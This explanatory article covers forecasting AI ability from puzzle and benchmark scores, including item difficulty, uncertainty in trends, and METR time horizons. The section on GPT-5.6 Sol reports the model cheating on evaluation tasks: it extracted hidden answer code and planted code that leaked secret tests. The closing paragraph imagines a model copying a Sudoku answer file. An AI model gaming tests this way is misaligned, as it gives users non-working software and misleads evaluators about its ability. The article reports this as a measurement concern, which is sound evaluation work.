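Luck on three instances can therefore move the forecast by about eight months. The shift in the date is the error in difficulty divided by the yearly growth in ability, so each 0.1 units of error moves the date by about two months. If GPT-5 solves no instances, the tester learns only that the puzzle is hard. At the usual 95% confidence level, GPT-5's true success rate would be below 14%, which puts the 50% date no earlier than about June 2026.

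The slope matters just as much. If it is 2 instead of 4, the same 10% success rate implies a difficulty of 3.75 and a date of August 2027. The growth rate is also uncertain, and the researchers' range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year changes the original one-year wait to between 10 and 15 months.

Some of these errors have a known direction. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who uses an overestimated difficulty will predict too late a date for the solution.

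The formula can also be used to estimate a model's ability from its results on a puzzle. Suppose a new model is equally likely to have an ability of 2.65, 3.20 or 3.75. At those abilities, it would solve an instance of the puzzle 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, respectively. After one success, the probability that it has the highest ability rises from 33% to 60%. After nine successes in ten attempts, that probability rises to about 98%.

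The calculation assumes that a puzzle measures only general ability, so ten small puzzles may provide less information than they appear to. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions even among large benchmarks. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Results on a single puzzle can be much more peculiar. GPT-5 failed all five easy Sudokus but solved most of the hard ones.

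Suppose a model's skill at a given puzzle typically differs from its general ability by 0.55 units, or a year's progress. Testing the model on 10,000 instances of that puzzle won't remove this error, because all the instances share it. With 25 unrelated puzzles, the typical error falls to a fifth, or about two and a half months of progress. Adding puzzles is therefore the better way to measure general capability, even if it leaves fewer instances of each.

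Results on BIG-bench support this advice. "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" reports that Owen (2024) found average performance on the benchmark to be predictable from training compute, but not performance on individual tasks. nostalgebraist was right that predictions about one ability are unreliable, but forecasts of averages are more reliable.

Averages have a drawback too, because nobody can tell from an ability score of 3.20 what a model will do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to anything outside them, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

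### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons agree fairly well with models' estimated ability, which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon in Ho and colleagues' data.

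However, even this scale depends on what the testers count as a solution. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

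| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is a factor of 24, or about 4.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons double every four to five months, so changing only how cheating is treated moves the model one and a half to two years along the trend.

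METR usually counts cheating as failure. For most purposes this is the best of the three rules, because a program that passes the tests by cheating doesn't help a user who wants working software. But the rule may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the runs in which it cheated avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

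METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

A model with tools can produce the right answer without solving the puzzle. If it finds a Sudoku's answer file on the test computer and copies the 81 digits, the checking program will mark the grid as correct. The forecaster needs to decide before the test whether this counts as solving the puzzle, and someone has to read the record of what the model did, because the finished grid looks the same either way.
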